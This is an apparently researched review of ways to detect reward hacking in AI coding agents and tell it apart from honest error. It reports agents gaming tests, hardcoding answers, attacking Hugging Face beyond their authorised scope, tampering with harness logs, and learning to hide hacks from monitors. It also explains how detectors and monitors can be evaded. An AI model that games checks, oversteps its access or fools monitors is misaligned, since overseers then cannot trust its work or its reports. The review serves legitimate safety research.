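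In one of these runs, DeepSeek V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store. It wrote a validation method and said that the configuration loader would call it. The loader checks only top-level settings, so the method never ran. Writing the method made sense only if the agent believed the loader would call it.

False claims are not a useful signal on their own, because 97 percent of the successful runs contained at least one. Even in the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect. A monitor would have to find the claim that the faulty code depends on, which Wang and colleagues did by hand after working out how to fix the patch.

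The lack of such a claim doesn't suggest gaming either. For 61 of the failed patches, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. In one, Qwen3.6 wrote a diff by hand and put the wrong line count in its header, which cut off the end of a file. The model's reasoning contained no mistaken belief that would explain the error.

### Whether a false belief is evidence of honest error

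A sincerely stated false belief can be evidence of honest error if the defect follows from it. The strength of this evidence is unknown because Wang and colleagues had no gaming cases for comparison. If their 188 failures were all honest, about 68 percent of honest errors would come with such a claim. If 10 percent of gamed submissions also came with one, finding one would favour honest error by nearly 7 to 1. At 60 percent, it would be almost worthless as evidence.

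A monitor can check whether an agent behaved as though its stated belief were true, but can't observe whether the agent was sincere. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. The Django agent's test and DeepSeek's validation method both fit the stated beliefs. A belief the agent stated before writing the code is also better evidence than one that first appears after a test has failed, when it may be an excuse.

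The monitor should also check whether the agent saw evidence against its belief and how certain it was. On a forum project, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to stop ordinary users from creating reserved tags. It asked itself whether the tags were case-sensitive, answered "Probably exact" and moved on. The forum converts tags to lower case, so a user could get around the restriction by typing a tag in capitals. The agent had noticed the question and guessed, which is closer to recklessness than the Django mistake is. In another run, the same model kept an assignment that could disturb loops over arrays, reasoning that "tests won't check". That patch passed its tests, but the agent's stated reason points towards gaming.

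A false belief can also be a convenient excuse for a shortcut. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B to prefer certain answers and then instructed it to do the opposite. The model increasingly wrote plausible justifications for ignoring the instructions. A small monitor correctly flagged some answers when it saw them alone but approved them after reading the reasoning, although the reasoning misled a more capable monitor in at most 2 of about 60 cases. These were not coding tasks, but a false belief that excuses a shortcut should probably count as weaker evidence of honest error than one that saved the agent no work.

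Asking the agent about its conduct afterwards may not reveal whether it was gaming the task or made an honest error. OpenAI trained models to confess when they had broken instructions, and found that they were more likely to fail to confess when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Treating a denial as a sign of guilt could therefore penalise agents that made honest errors.

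*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends using the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about motive, then changing the situation to test them. A related forum post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, describes how Kimi K2 Thinking kept hardcoding answers to a validation set. It stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it risked hardcoding. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, but the model may also have taken the question as a sign that someone was watching.

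As a test of motive, Wang and colleagues' replays have the same limitation, because an agent that had knowingly cut a corner might also fix it once a message pointed it out. Supplying the missing fact without comment would be more informative. For the Django patch, an investigator could rerun the task in an environment where the tests work, so that the agent sees its own test fail on the integer 1. An agent that had made an honest mistake would probably repair the guard, while one that only wanted a passing result might change or delete the test.

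## With and without the agent's reasoning: the Terminal Wrench experiment

Tracing a defect to a false belief, as Wang and colleagues did, works only if the agent writes its beliefs down. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how well a monitor recognises gaming when it can read everything the agent wrote, when another model has rewritten the reasoning, and when the agent's commentary is missing. They compared gaming with honest success, so their figures don't show how well reasoning helps a monitor tell gaming from honest error.

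### Three versions of each gaming run

Bercovich and colleagues began with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that work on the command line. The tasks include configuring services, training models and writing software, and each has its own automatic tests. The researchers added a prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 tasks.

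The dataset contains 3,632 gaming runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In another 2,352 runs, the same models solved tasks legitimately without the extra prompt. In 62 percent of the gaming runs, the agent produced a "hollow implementation", code that passes every test but has no real logic. In other runs, the agent made up the expected output, read the answer key or replaced system programs.

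GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor and gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It scored every gaming run three times: first in full, then after a model had rewritten the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and finally with only the commands and their outputs.

| Version of the gaming runs | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives | Mean score, gaming runs | Mean score, legitimate runs |
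|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning rewritten | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Commentary removed | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

### Why AUC hides most of the loss

From the first row to the last, AUC falls by only 0.05, but the true positive rate drops by almost half. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the monitor wrongly flags about 118 legitimate runs. It catches 2,991 gaming runs in the full version, 2,247 with rewritten reasoning and 1,598 without commentary.

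AUC is the average true positive rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. False positive rates below 5 percent make up only a twentieth of that average, so a monitor that caught no gaming runs at those rates could still have an AUC of 0.95. Most of the average comes from cut-offs that flag so many honest runs that few developers would use them. The AUC of 0.92 in the last row means that the monitor catches at least 94 percent of gaming runs, on average, at false positive rates above 5 percent.

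The monitor still gives gaming runs without commentary a mean score of 0.82, compared with 0.18 for legitimate runs. But a few legitimate runs also score highly, and the published averages imply that keeping false positives to 5 percent requires a cut-off of at least 0.76. Many of the gaming runs that the monitor misses probably still look suspicious but score below that cut-off.

### Differences between agents and exploits

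The loss also depends on which model did the cheating.

| Agent | AUC, full | AUC, reasoning rewritten | AUC, commentary removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models cheat in ways that are easier to see from their actions. GPT-5.4 was also the monitor, so it may simply be better at recognising its own style. When given the cheating prompt, Claude solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 runs, while Gemini did so in 38 of 2,163. The mix of blatant and borderline cases among the gaming runs may therefore differ between models.

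Rewriting the reasoning reduced AUC by 0.02 overall. The drop was largest for "algorithmic simplification" (0.04), where a trivially simple method happens to pass the tests, and "constraint loopholes" (0.03), which follow the letter of the task but not its intent. These differences are small, but they make sense. The four-divisor prime counter is an algorithmic simplification, and its code could equally come from an honest mistake, so a monitor needs the agent's reasoning more.

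### The cheating prompt was still in the full version

The full version gave the monitor another large clue, because it apparently still included the cheating prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) quotes the dataset's documentation, which indicates that only the other two versions had this prompt removed. The legitimate runs never contained it, so the monitor could have identified many gaming runs from their instructions. Belenky and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only which words appeared in the first two steps had an AUC of about 0.97, the same as GPT-5.4 reading the full runs.

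The fall from 0.82 to 0.62 therefore reflects both removing the prompt and rewriting the reasoning, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. A monitor in ordinary use would rarely see a user ask an agent to cheat, so the first row is a poor guide to how well the monitor would perform there. The fall from 0.62 to 0.44 is better evidence of how much the agent's words help the monitor, because neither of those versions includes the prompt.

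Some of the rewritten runs still revealed the assignment. Belenky and colleagues' filter flagged 34 percent of them, including some in which the agent called itself an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". They designed the filter to drop runs when in doubt, so the true share may be lower. On a test set without the flagged runs, GPT-5.4 caught 71 percent of the gaming at a 5 percent false positive rate. This suggests that leaks do not explain the monitor's success with rewritten reasoning. The 71 percent figure is rough because it depends on the 11 highest-scoring of 219 legitimate runs.

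### What the other design choices mean

One advantage of telling an agent to bypass the tests is that it knows it is gaming them. But it also has no reason to hide its plan, so its reasoning is probably more candid than that of an agent cheating against the user's wishes. Training can make reasoning even less informative. The instructed agent's commands are probably more revealing too, because it may search openly for the test scripts. Both effects would make gaming look easier to detect than it would be when nobody asked for it.

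The monitor may have been detecting the instruction to cheat as well as the cheating. Besides the gaming runs, the cheating prompt produced 1,216 legitimate solutions and 1,441 runs that earned no reward. When Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score a sample of these two groups, the median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for runs without the prompt. They argue that the monitor correctly detected the adversarial context, and they left these runs out of their comparison. Some of the unrewarded runs may contain failed attempts to cheat. But if a legitimate solution gets a high score because the agent discusses an instruction to cheat, the monitor has misjudged what the agent did.

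The legitimate runs have exactly the same mean score, 0.1777, in all three rows, so Bercovich and colleagues seem to have scored these runs once, with their commentary intact, and reused the results. If so, the last row compares gaming runs without commentary to honest runs with it. Without their commentary, some honest runs might look more suspicious because the explanation for an odd command would be missing. The true positive rate at 5 percent false positives would then be below 0.44. It could instead be higher if some of the commentary in the honest runs had alarmed the monitor.

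Every legitimate run in the comparison succeeded, which is its most serious limitation for judging honest error. The 1,441 unrewarded runs are a poor substitute for honest failures, because an agent with the cheating prompt may have failed at an exploit or at the task itself. Belenky and colleagues treat these agents as having refused to cheat, but the lack of a reward alone doesn't establish that. Quan and colleagues take the safer approach of excluding the unrewarded runs from their benchmark's yes-or-no labels as ambiguous. A better test would rerun the tasks without the cheating prompt, keep the honest failures, and remove the commentary from every run.

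### A much cheaper detector

Using a large model to read every run is expensive, so Belenky and colleagues trained a small one on the Terminal Wrench data. Their encoder turns a transcript into a list of 128 numbers. They trained it to produce similar numbers for runs that matched on whether the run earned a reward, whether the agent cheated, and whether the agent had received the cheating prompt. A simple classifier then used the numbers to estimate the probability of gaming. The encoder has about 14 million parameters and took 15 hours to train on a laptop.

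The researchers excluded the full gaming runs because of the prompt, and they also excluded the rewritten runs that their filter had flagged. They tested the encoder on 690 runs from tasks that were not in its training data. It had an AUC of 0.947 and caught 83 percent of the gaming at a 5 percent false positive rate. This test was harder than the original test because the non-gaming runs included some by agents that had received the cheating prompt.

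On the 442 runs that GPT-5.4 also scored, the encoder caught 91 percent of the gaming and GPT-5.4 caught 71 percent. However, the encoder had trained on thousands of runs by the same three models, while GPT-5.4 had only a general prompt, so the encoder's advantage may not carry over to other agents or benchmarks.

Belenky and colleagues estimate, without having measured either cost, that GPT-5.4 costs about one US cent per run and the encoder about one ten-thousandth of a cent. They put GPT-5.4's cost at between 1,000 and 100,000 times the encoder's. Even at the low end of that range, it would be practical to check every run with the encoder.

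The encoder relied heavily on the agent's natural-language reasoning. When the researchers removed this reasoning from the test runs, the encoder's AUC fell to 0.62 and it caught only 9 percent of the gaming. Part of the drop occurred because the encoder was unfamiliar with runs that lacked reasoning. A second encoder, trained on such runs, had an AUC of 0.76 and caught 23 percent. It did best when agents inspected the test scripts or searched for secrets, and tended to miss gaming when agents only listed and read ordinary files.

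Belenky and colleagues' conclusion that actions carry a real but weak signal is true for their small encoder, but GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.92 using only the commands and outputs of gaming runs. The commentary left in its comparison runs may have raised that score, but GPT-5.4 was probably still making much better use of the actions than the encoder did.

Using both encoders together would not have helped much. Among 500 test runs, the first encoder caught 143 of 167 gaming runs. The second caught 7 more but also flagged 43 clean runs that the first had passed.

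The encoder's output is also easy to manipulate. Claude Haiku reworded the reasoning, but not the commands, in 30 gaming runs that the encoder had caught, and the encoder then missed 7 of them. In an artificial sequence designed to look clean, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of gaming from 0.3 percent to 88 percent. A detector like this takes little compute to run and could help choose runs for closer review, but an agent that could experiment with it would probably find ways to evade it.

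### Other datasets and monitors

Quan and colleagues' benchmark, RH-Detect, combines eleven datasets, so it is a broader test of what reasoning adds. They added Terminal Wrench too late to use it in their reported experiments, and most of the responses they tested are much shorter than an agent's run. They compared gaming responses with clean ones and, unlike Bercovich and colleagues, removed the reasoning from both.

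| Monitor | AUC, everything | AUC, reasoning removed | AUC, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |

Qwen Flash did slightly worse without the reasoning, and its AUC fell by about as much as GPT-5.4's did in Terminal Wrench when the rewritten reasoning disappeared. GPT-5 Nano's score didn't change. The smallest monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, improved by 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.08. The reasoning may have persuaded it that a shortcut was acceptable, as happened to the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment, or the extra text may have distracted it. (Qwen3.5-4B read a larger set of responses than the other two, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs.)

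All three monitors performed poorly when given only the reasoning. Some responses probably contained no marked reasoning, which would lower these scores and make removing reasoning seem less harmful. Quan and colleagues report only AUC for Qwen Flash and GPT-5 Nano in this comparison, which could hide a larger loss at a strict false positive rate, as it did in Terminal Wrench.

In another test, a model quoted the most suspicious passages and the monitor judged only those. Qwen Flash's AUC was 0.958 when it chose the passages itself, close to its score with the full text, but fell to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them. The accuracy of a monitor that reads only extracts therefore depends on how well the selecting model chooses them.

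The four strongest monitors with results for all the datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain multi-turn runs with tools, than on the others. Qwen Flash, for example, scored 80 percent on these two and 96 percent on the rest. The datasets also differ in their tasks and labels, so the length of the runs may not be the main cause of the gap.

Trained detectors can also perform poorly on new data. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until they had left out each dataset once. Training improved AUC on five of the six but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with exploitable scoring rules. Belenky and colleagues trained their encoder only on Terminal Wrench, so it could also perform poorly on other data.

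### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents in Terminal Wrench cheated because a prompt told them to, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so investigators had to infer their motives. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

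The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve through that flaw. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private datasets. Those actions alone look like an attempt to steal answers, but the agents' reasoning suggests a different main goal. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so the agents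 could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

The agents were wrong about how the scorer would catch them, and that false belief explains much of what they did. Their behavior was still not an honest error, because they knew they were trying to get around the task. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a scan of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

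To estimate how common each motive was, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It judged that the scorer was the primary motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30 percent. METR notes that these two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want to see other runs to learn how the scorer had treated them.

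These figures are only a rough guide because the investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing, and about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with the commit message "isolated diagnostics". GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. According to a second analysis, the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

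There is also no useful comparison group, because over 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Many had been studying the scorer for days, so an interest in the scorer may describe what nearly all of them were working on without explaining why a particular agent joined. In their reasoning, the agents often didn't explain clearly how the attack would help, and expressed only a hope of finding something useful.

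The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Many were missing some activity, and in at least 96, about 7 percent of the total, agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed a false output or a command that never ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but they show that a monitor can't always trust even the harness's log.

METR searched for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would see their actions but not their reasoning, which makes the reasoning more believable in this case. Outsiders can check METR's interpretation only to a limited extent, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the reasoning.

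The investigators also could not test their explanation by rerunning the agents, because about 95 percent of the attackers used a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. With access to it, the investigators could have told new agents that nobody would check how they obtained the flag, then watched whether those agents submitted the calculated flags or still looked for a way into Hugging Face.

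## What training does to the agent's reasoning as evidence

METR could work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents had written down what they hoped to find there, but not every agent does this. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the output, so an agent's behaviour can change while its reasoning still describes an honest attempt. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning.

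### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of initially identical models on the same prompts. One model in each pair earned reward for doing what the prompt asked. The other earned reward for different behaviour, which Yan and Hewitt counted as a hack.

The experiments used three tasks. In the length task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward went only to responses that exceeded it. In the judging task, the model split a preference score between two responses that people had liked equally, one by Gemini and one by Claude, and the faulty reward favoured Gemini. In the coding task, each LeetCode problem had ten tests, and the faulty reward went to solutions that passed at least one and failed at least one. The models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30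 billion parameters.

A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. Yan and Hewitt scored it with a measure called intervention g-mean², which runs from 0 to 1:

score = adjusted catch rate × √(clearance rate, faulty-reward model × clearance rate, correct-reward model)

The first clearance rate is the share of the faulty-reward model's non-hacks that the monitor leaves unflagged. The second is the same share for all of the correct-reward model's outputs. The adjustment to the catch rate allows for hacks that would have happened anyway:

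adjusted catch rate = share of hacks flagged ÷ share of hacks due to the faulty reward (at most 1)

For example, gpt-oss-20b hacked on 67 percent of coding problems with the faulty reward and 15 percent with the correct one. The faulty reward therefore accounts for (67 − 15) ÷ 67, or 78 percent, of its hacks. A monitor that flagged 39 percent of the hacks would have an adjusted catch rate of 0.5. If both clearance rates were 0.9, its score would be 0.45.

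The real scores were lower. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Task | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, faulty reward | Score, GPT-5.6 Luna as monitor | Score, GPT-4.1 mini as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Judging | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Coding | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 | 0.00–0.15 |

On average, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words while their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Anyone who read both the reasoning and the response would probably call the extra length an honest error. That could fairly describe what the model was aware of, because training may have made its responses longer without giving it a plan to break the limit. A stated intention to do the task is therefore weaker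 evidence of honest error when a faulty reward may have shaped the model.

The coding results are weaker evidence about gaming than the other results. Code with an ordinary bug also passes some tests and fails others, so models trained to write correct code were still counted as hacking on 11 to 15 percent of problems. The score adjusts for these cases as a group, but no label identifies which individual failures were accidents.

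### Why a stronger monitor adds little

Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much more capable GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score only from 0.04 to 0.13. It made almost no difference in the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

In the coding task, the reasoning traces that the monitors flagged tended to contain a draft of the solution, which a capable monitor could check against the problem. The monitor was in effect reviewing code, which it could have done better with the final code. In some training runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left nothing in the trace to check.

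Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved a limit on what any monitor can gain from reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the behaviour the monitor is looking for. The uplift is the accuracy of a perfect monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of a perfect monitor that reads only the prompt. Then:

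0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the behaviour for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the reasoning cannot help any monitor, however capable. If it is 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 100 points and excludes no possible gain, so the formula is mainly useful for traces that carry very little information. The limit also covers only what the reasoning adds to the prompt, and a monitor that can see the code and test results has other information to use.

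A monitor needs the trace to contain information about the agent's output, but not all such information is useful. The reasoning about the prime counter might let a monitor predict its variable names but not whether it takes a shortcut. A real monitor can also fail to use relevant information, for which Anwar and colleagues distinguish two reasons. An information gap occurs when the monitor is wrong about what output will follow from the reasoning. Elicitation error is a failure to evaluate the output correctly, which would remain even if the monitor knew exactly what the output was.

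The length task seems to have a large information gap. Yan and Hewitt had the original, untrained models write responses from the faulty-reward models' reasoning. These responses exceeded the length limit 85 to 93 percent of the time, although the researchers had set the limit so that only about a tenth of the untrained models' responses normally would. The reasoning listed so many topics that a long response followed, but the monitor usually missed this.

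The theory is harder to apply to the difference between gaming and honest error. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, and they say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties of the model's internal process. Motive is such a property, because the four-divisor prime counter has the same code whether the agent was careless or cheating. The inequality should still hold for motive, but it is hard to measure how much a trace reveals about motive without an independent record of that motive.

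Experiments support the finding that reasoning can become misleading even when the reasoning itself is neither rewarded nor penalised. In a mathematics task whose checker accepted any negative number, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write sensible working and then give a negative answer, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. The same thing happened when a model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and was rewarded for any statement that compiled.

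### OpenAI's more encouraging results

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments and reports that most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. Some evaluations change the agent's situation and test whether a monitor can tell why its behaviour changed. Others test whether a monitor can tell which of several known solution routes the agent took, or whether the agent's output has a property such as reward hacking. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they saw the agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals sycophancy.

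Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the model's reasoning. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

These results are compatible with the experiments with faulty rewards. Yan and Hewitt rewarded the wrong behaviour throughout training, while OpenAI presumably rewarded the intended behaviour most of the time. Some of OpenAI's evaluations also add a hint to the prompt. Yan and Hewitt point out that reasoning often mentions such a hint, which makes the monitor's job easier than when the model has learned the behaviour in training. OpenAI's evidence is also a year old and covers only two runs, so it may not apply to newer models.

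OpenAI also tried asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", and letting the monitor read the reasoning that came before the reply. This improved monitorability, especially when the agent had originally reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor only the reply helped less. A monitor that questions an agent about the four-divisor rule should therefore also read the agent's reasoning before the answer, if the system exposes it.

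### Restoring the link between reasoning and behaviour

Yan and Hewitt found that models can learn to state what a faulty reward favours. They collected outputs and rewards from a first training run, and another model proposed descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when it appeared in the prompt. In a second training run, they added this description to half the prompts but trained the model as though those prompts had not contained it. The model learned to bring up the description on its own, with reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

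The share of hacks flagged rose from 18 to 85 percent, while the average hack rate fell only from 87 to 79 percent. The method mostly makes hacking easier to detect and does little to prevent it. It also caused false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the judging task. Their reasoning there now described a reward for giving equal scores regardless of quality, which a monitor could easily mistake for cheating.

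A second paper by the information-theory group, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), starts with models whose reasoning has already become uninformative. The model writes several traces and outputs for each prompt, and a trace earns reward if it makes its own output more likely than the other traces do. A vague trace that would fit any of the outputs earns little. To keep the model from inventing a private code, a penalty discourages changes in which outputs follow from a given trace. The method uses no labels and no monitor.

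The researchers tested this on a coding model that had learned to fool a monitor and on a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.4% | 37.4% | 86.3% hacks | 26.6% hacks |
| Customer support, GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 93.1% | 55.6% denied a defect | 24.5% denied a defect |

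For the coding model, the false positive rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The likelihood ratio of a flag therefore rose from about 0.5, slight evidence against hacking, to nearly 10. A model rewarded just for writing more produced traces of about the same length but reached a recall of only 3.9 percent, so longer reasoning was not the main cause of the change.

Most of the practical benefit came from the model hacking less often. In 100 runs, the original coding model would hack about 86 times and the monitor would catch one. The retrained model would hack about 27 times, and the monitor would catch 10 and miss 17. Anwar and colleagues found that the retrained model had largely switched to reasoning that led to correct code.

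Some of those 17 misses may not be errors by the monitor. The study labeled code a hack if it passed the visible tests and failed held-out ones, so the off-by-one prime counter would also count as a hack. If the monitor read an honest trace and correctly judged that the agent wasn't gaming the tests, the study would still count a miss, which lowers recall.

### How early the reward is secure

A monitor can also test how much of the reasoning the agent needed. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task. They cut a trace off at several points, make the model answer immediately each time, and record how much reward the answers earn. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. (They call the method TRACE, but it is unrelated to the benchmark of the same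 name.)

Suppose the researchers cut off the reasoning after 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. An agent that copies a leaked answer might earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of about 0.94. An agent that works the problem out might earn 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of about 0.26. The researchers flag any score above the model's average before training, because they assume the model was not yet cheating then.

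When the answer was in the prompt, the method did much better than a monitor that read the full trace. Its F1 scores on two small coding models were 0.65 and 0.59, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 for a 32-billion-parameter monitor. When the loophole was a scorer that accepted any code containing the word "else", the scores were closer, at 0.59 for the method and 0.46 for the monitor. In mathematics, the method scored between 0.88 and 0.96, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor scored between 0.39 and 0.83.

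These tests compared hacks with honest successes. The method could in principle also help with honest errors, because an agent with a sincere but faulty algorithm would have to work it out before passing the visible tests. However, a capable agent could write any version of the prime counter with hardly any reasoning, so a monitor couldn't infer its motive from an early reward. Wang and colleagues accept that the method doesn't suit tasks the model can solve without reasoning. It also requires access to the model and the scoring program, and many extra answers for each trace.

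### Reading internal states

As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, called its internal states. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise patterns in them. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-8B as it solved programming-contest problems. The study collected 173,561 runs, mostly with prompts that allowed shortcuts, and in some runs the agent could edit the tests.

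The study's labels separate attempted shortcuts from successful ones. If an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, the run counts as an attempt but not as a success. The distinction made a large difference when agents could edit the tests. Probes trained only on successful exploits had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, so some of them tended to give attempts lower suspicion scores than honest runs. Probes trained on attempts had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.998. Attempts are therefore the better target for a monitor meant to detect motive.

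The best detector that needed no extra run of the language model combined probes with simple features of the final code and tests. It had an AUC of 0.997 and took about 8 milliseconds. But the code and test features alone had an AUC of 0.985, so most of this performance did not depend on the model's internal states. The probes helped more when agents could not edit the tests.

Jiang and colleagues also provide a rare comparison with honest failure. They removed "by any means necessary" from the prompt and ran the agent 3,040 times. It took a shortcut in 593 runs, and almost all the other 2,447 were honest failures. The detectors caught 76 to 96 percent of the shortcuts and flagged 1.5 to 3.0 percent of the honest runs. One probe caught 82 percent and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 27.

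That is much better than most evidence in this field, but the cases were fairly easy. In 570 of the 593 shortcuts, the agent had edited the tests. GPT-5.4 had labelled the runs from the final files and test results, so the probes learned to recognise shortcuts that were already visible there. The experiment doesn't show that internal states could reveal why an agent stopped at four divisors. On a different set of coding tasks, one probe had an AUC of 0.92, but the probe that had done best in the original validation fell to 0.63.

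### When the monitor's verdict becomes a reward

Developers can also use a monitor during training and reduce the reward whenever it flags a run. As METR warned, the agent may then learn to game the task in ways the monitor misses, which would make clean-looking evidence a weaker sign of honesty.

In the information-theory study, a coding model penalised by a reasoning monitor hacked less for about 400 training steps, then learned to hack with innocent-looking reasoning. Jiang and colleagues saw the same problem with a penalty based on the words in the final files. The detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and it missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. A probe not used in the training still flagged 96 percent of them, which is a good reason to keep some evidence out of training.

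Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this more systematically in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B mainly on a coding task where the model could replace the function that ran its tests. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors read its output or its internal states, and it learned to get past both kinds. When the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30 to 34 percent.

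A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. The simulated monitors' mistakes were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing monitors for how well they withstand training and using more capable judges. They also recommend including easier problems, which give the model more chances to earn reward honestly. For probes, they suggest dropping flagged runs from training rather than penalising them. This stopped the model from shifting its internal states to avoid the probe, though the model could still exploit the probe's existing blind spots.

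They also recommend flagging more runs, even if that means more false alarms. That may be reasonable in training, where a false alarm might waste one run among thousands. It would be poor advice for an incident investigation, where each extra flag could lead investigators to accuse an agent of gaming when it had made an honest mistake.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with penalties. Strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and the probes remained accurate. One likely reason is that their probes were trained on the same kind of task, whereas most of Wong and colleagues' probes were trained on other data. Wong and colleagues also suppressed hacking when they used a probe trained on the same loophole, but the model's internal states still shifted away from that probe in new training runs. Both studies found that weak penalties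 did little.

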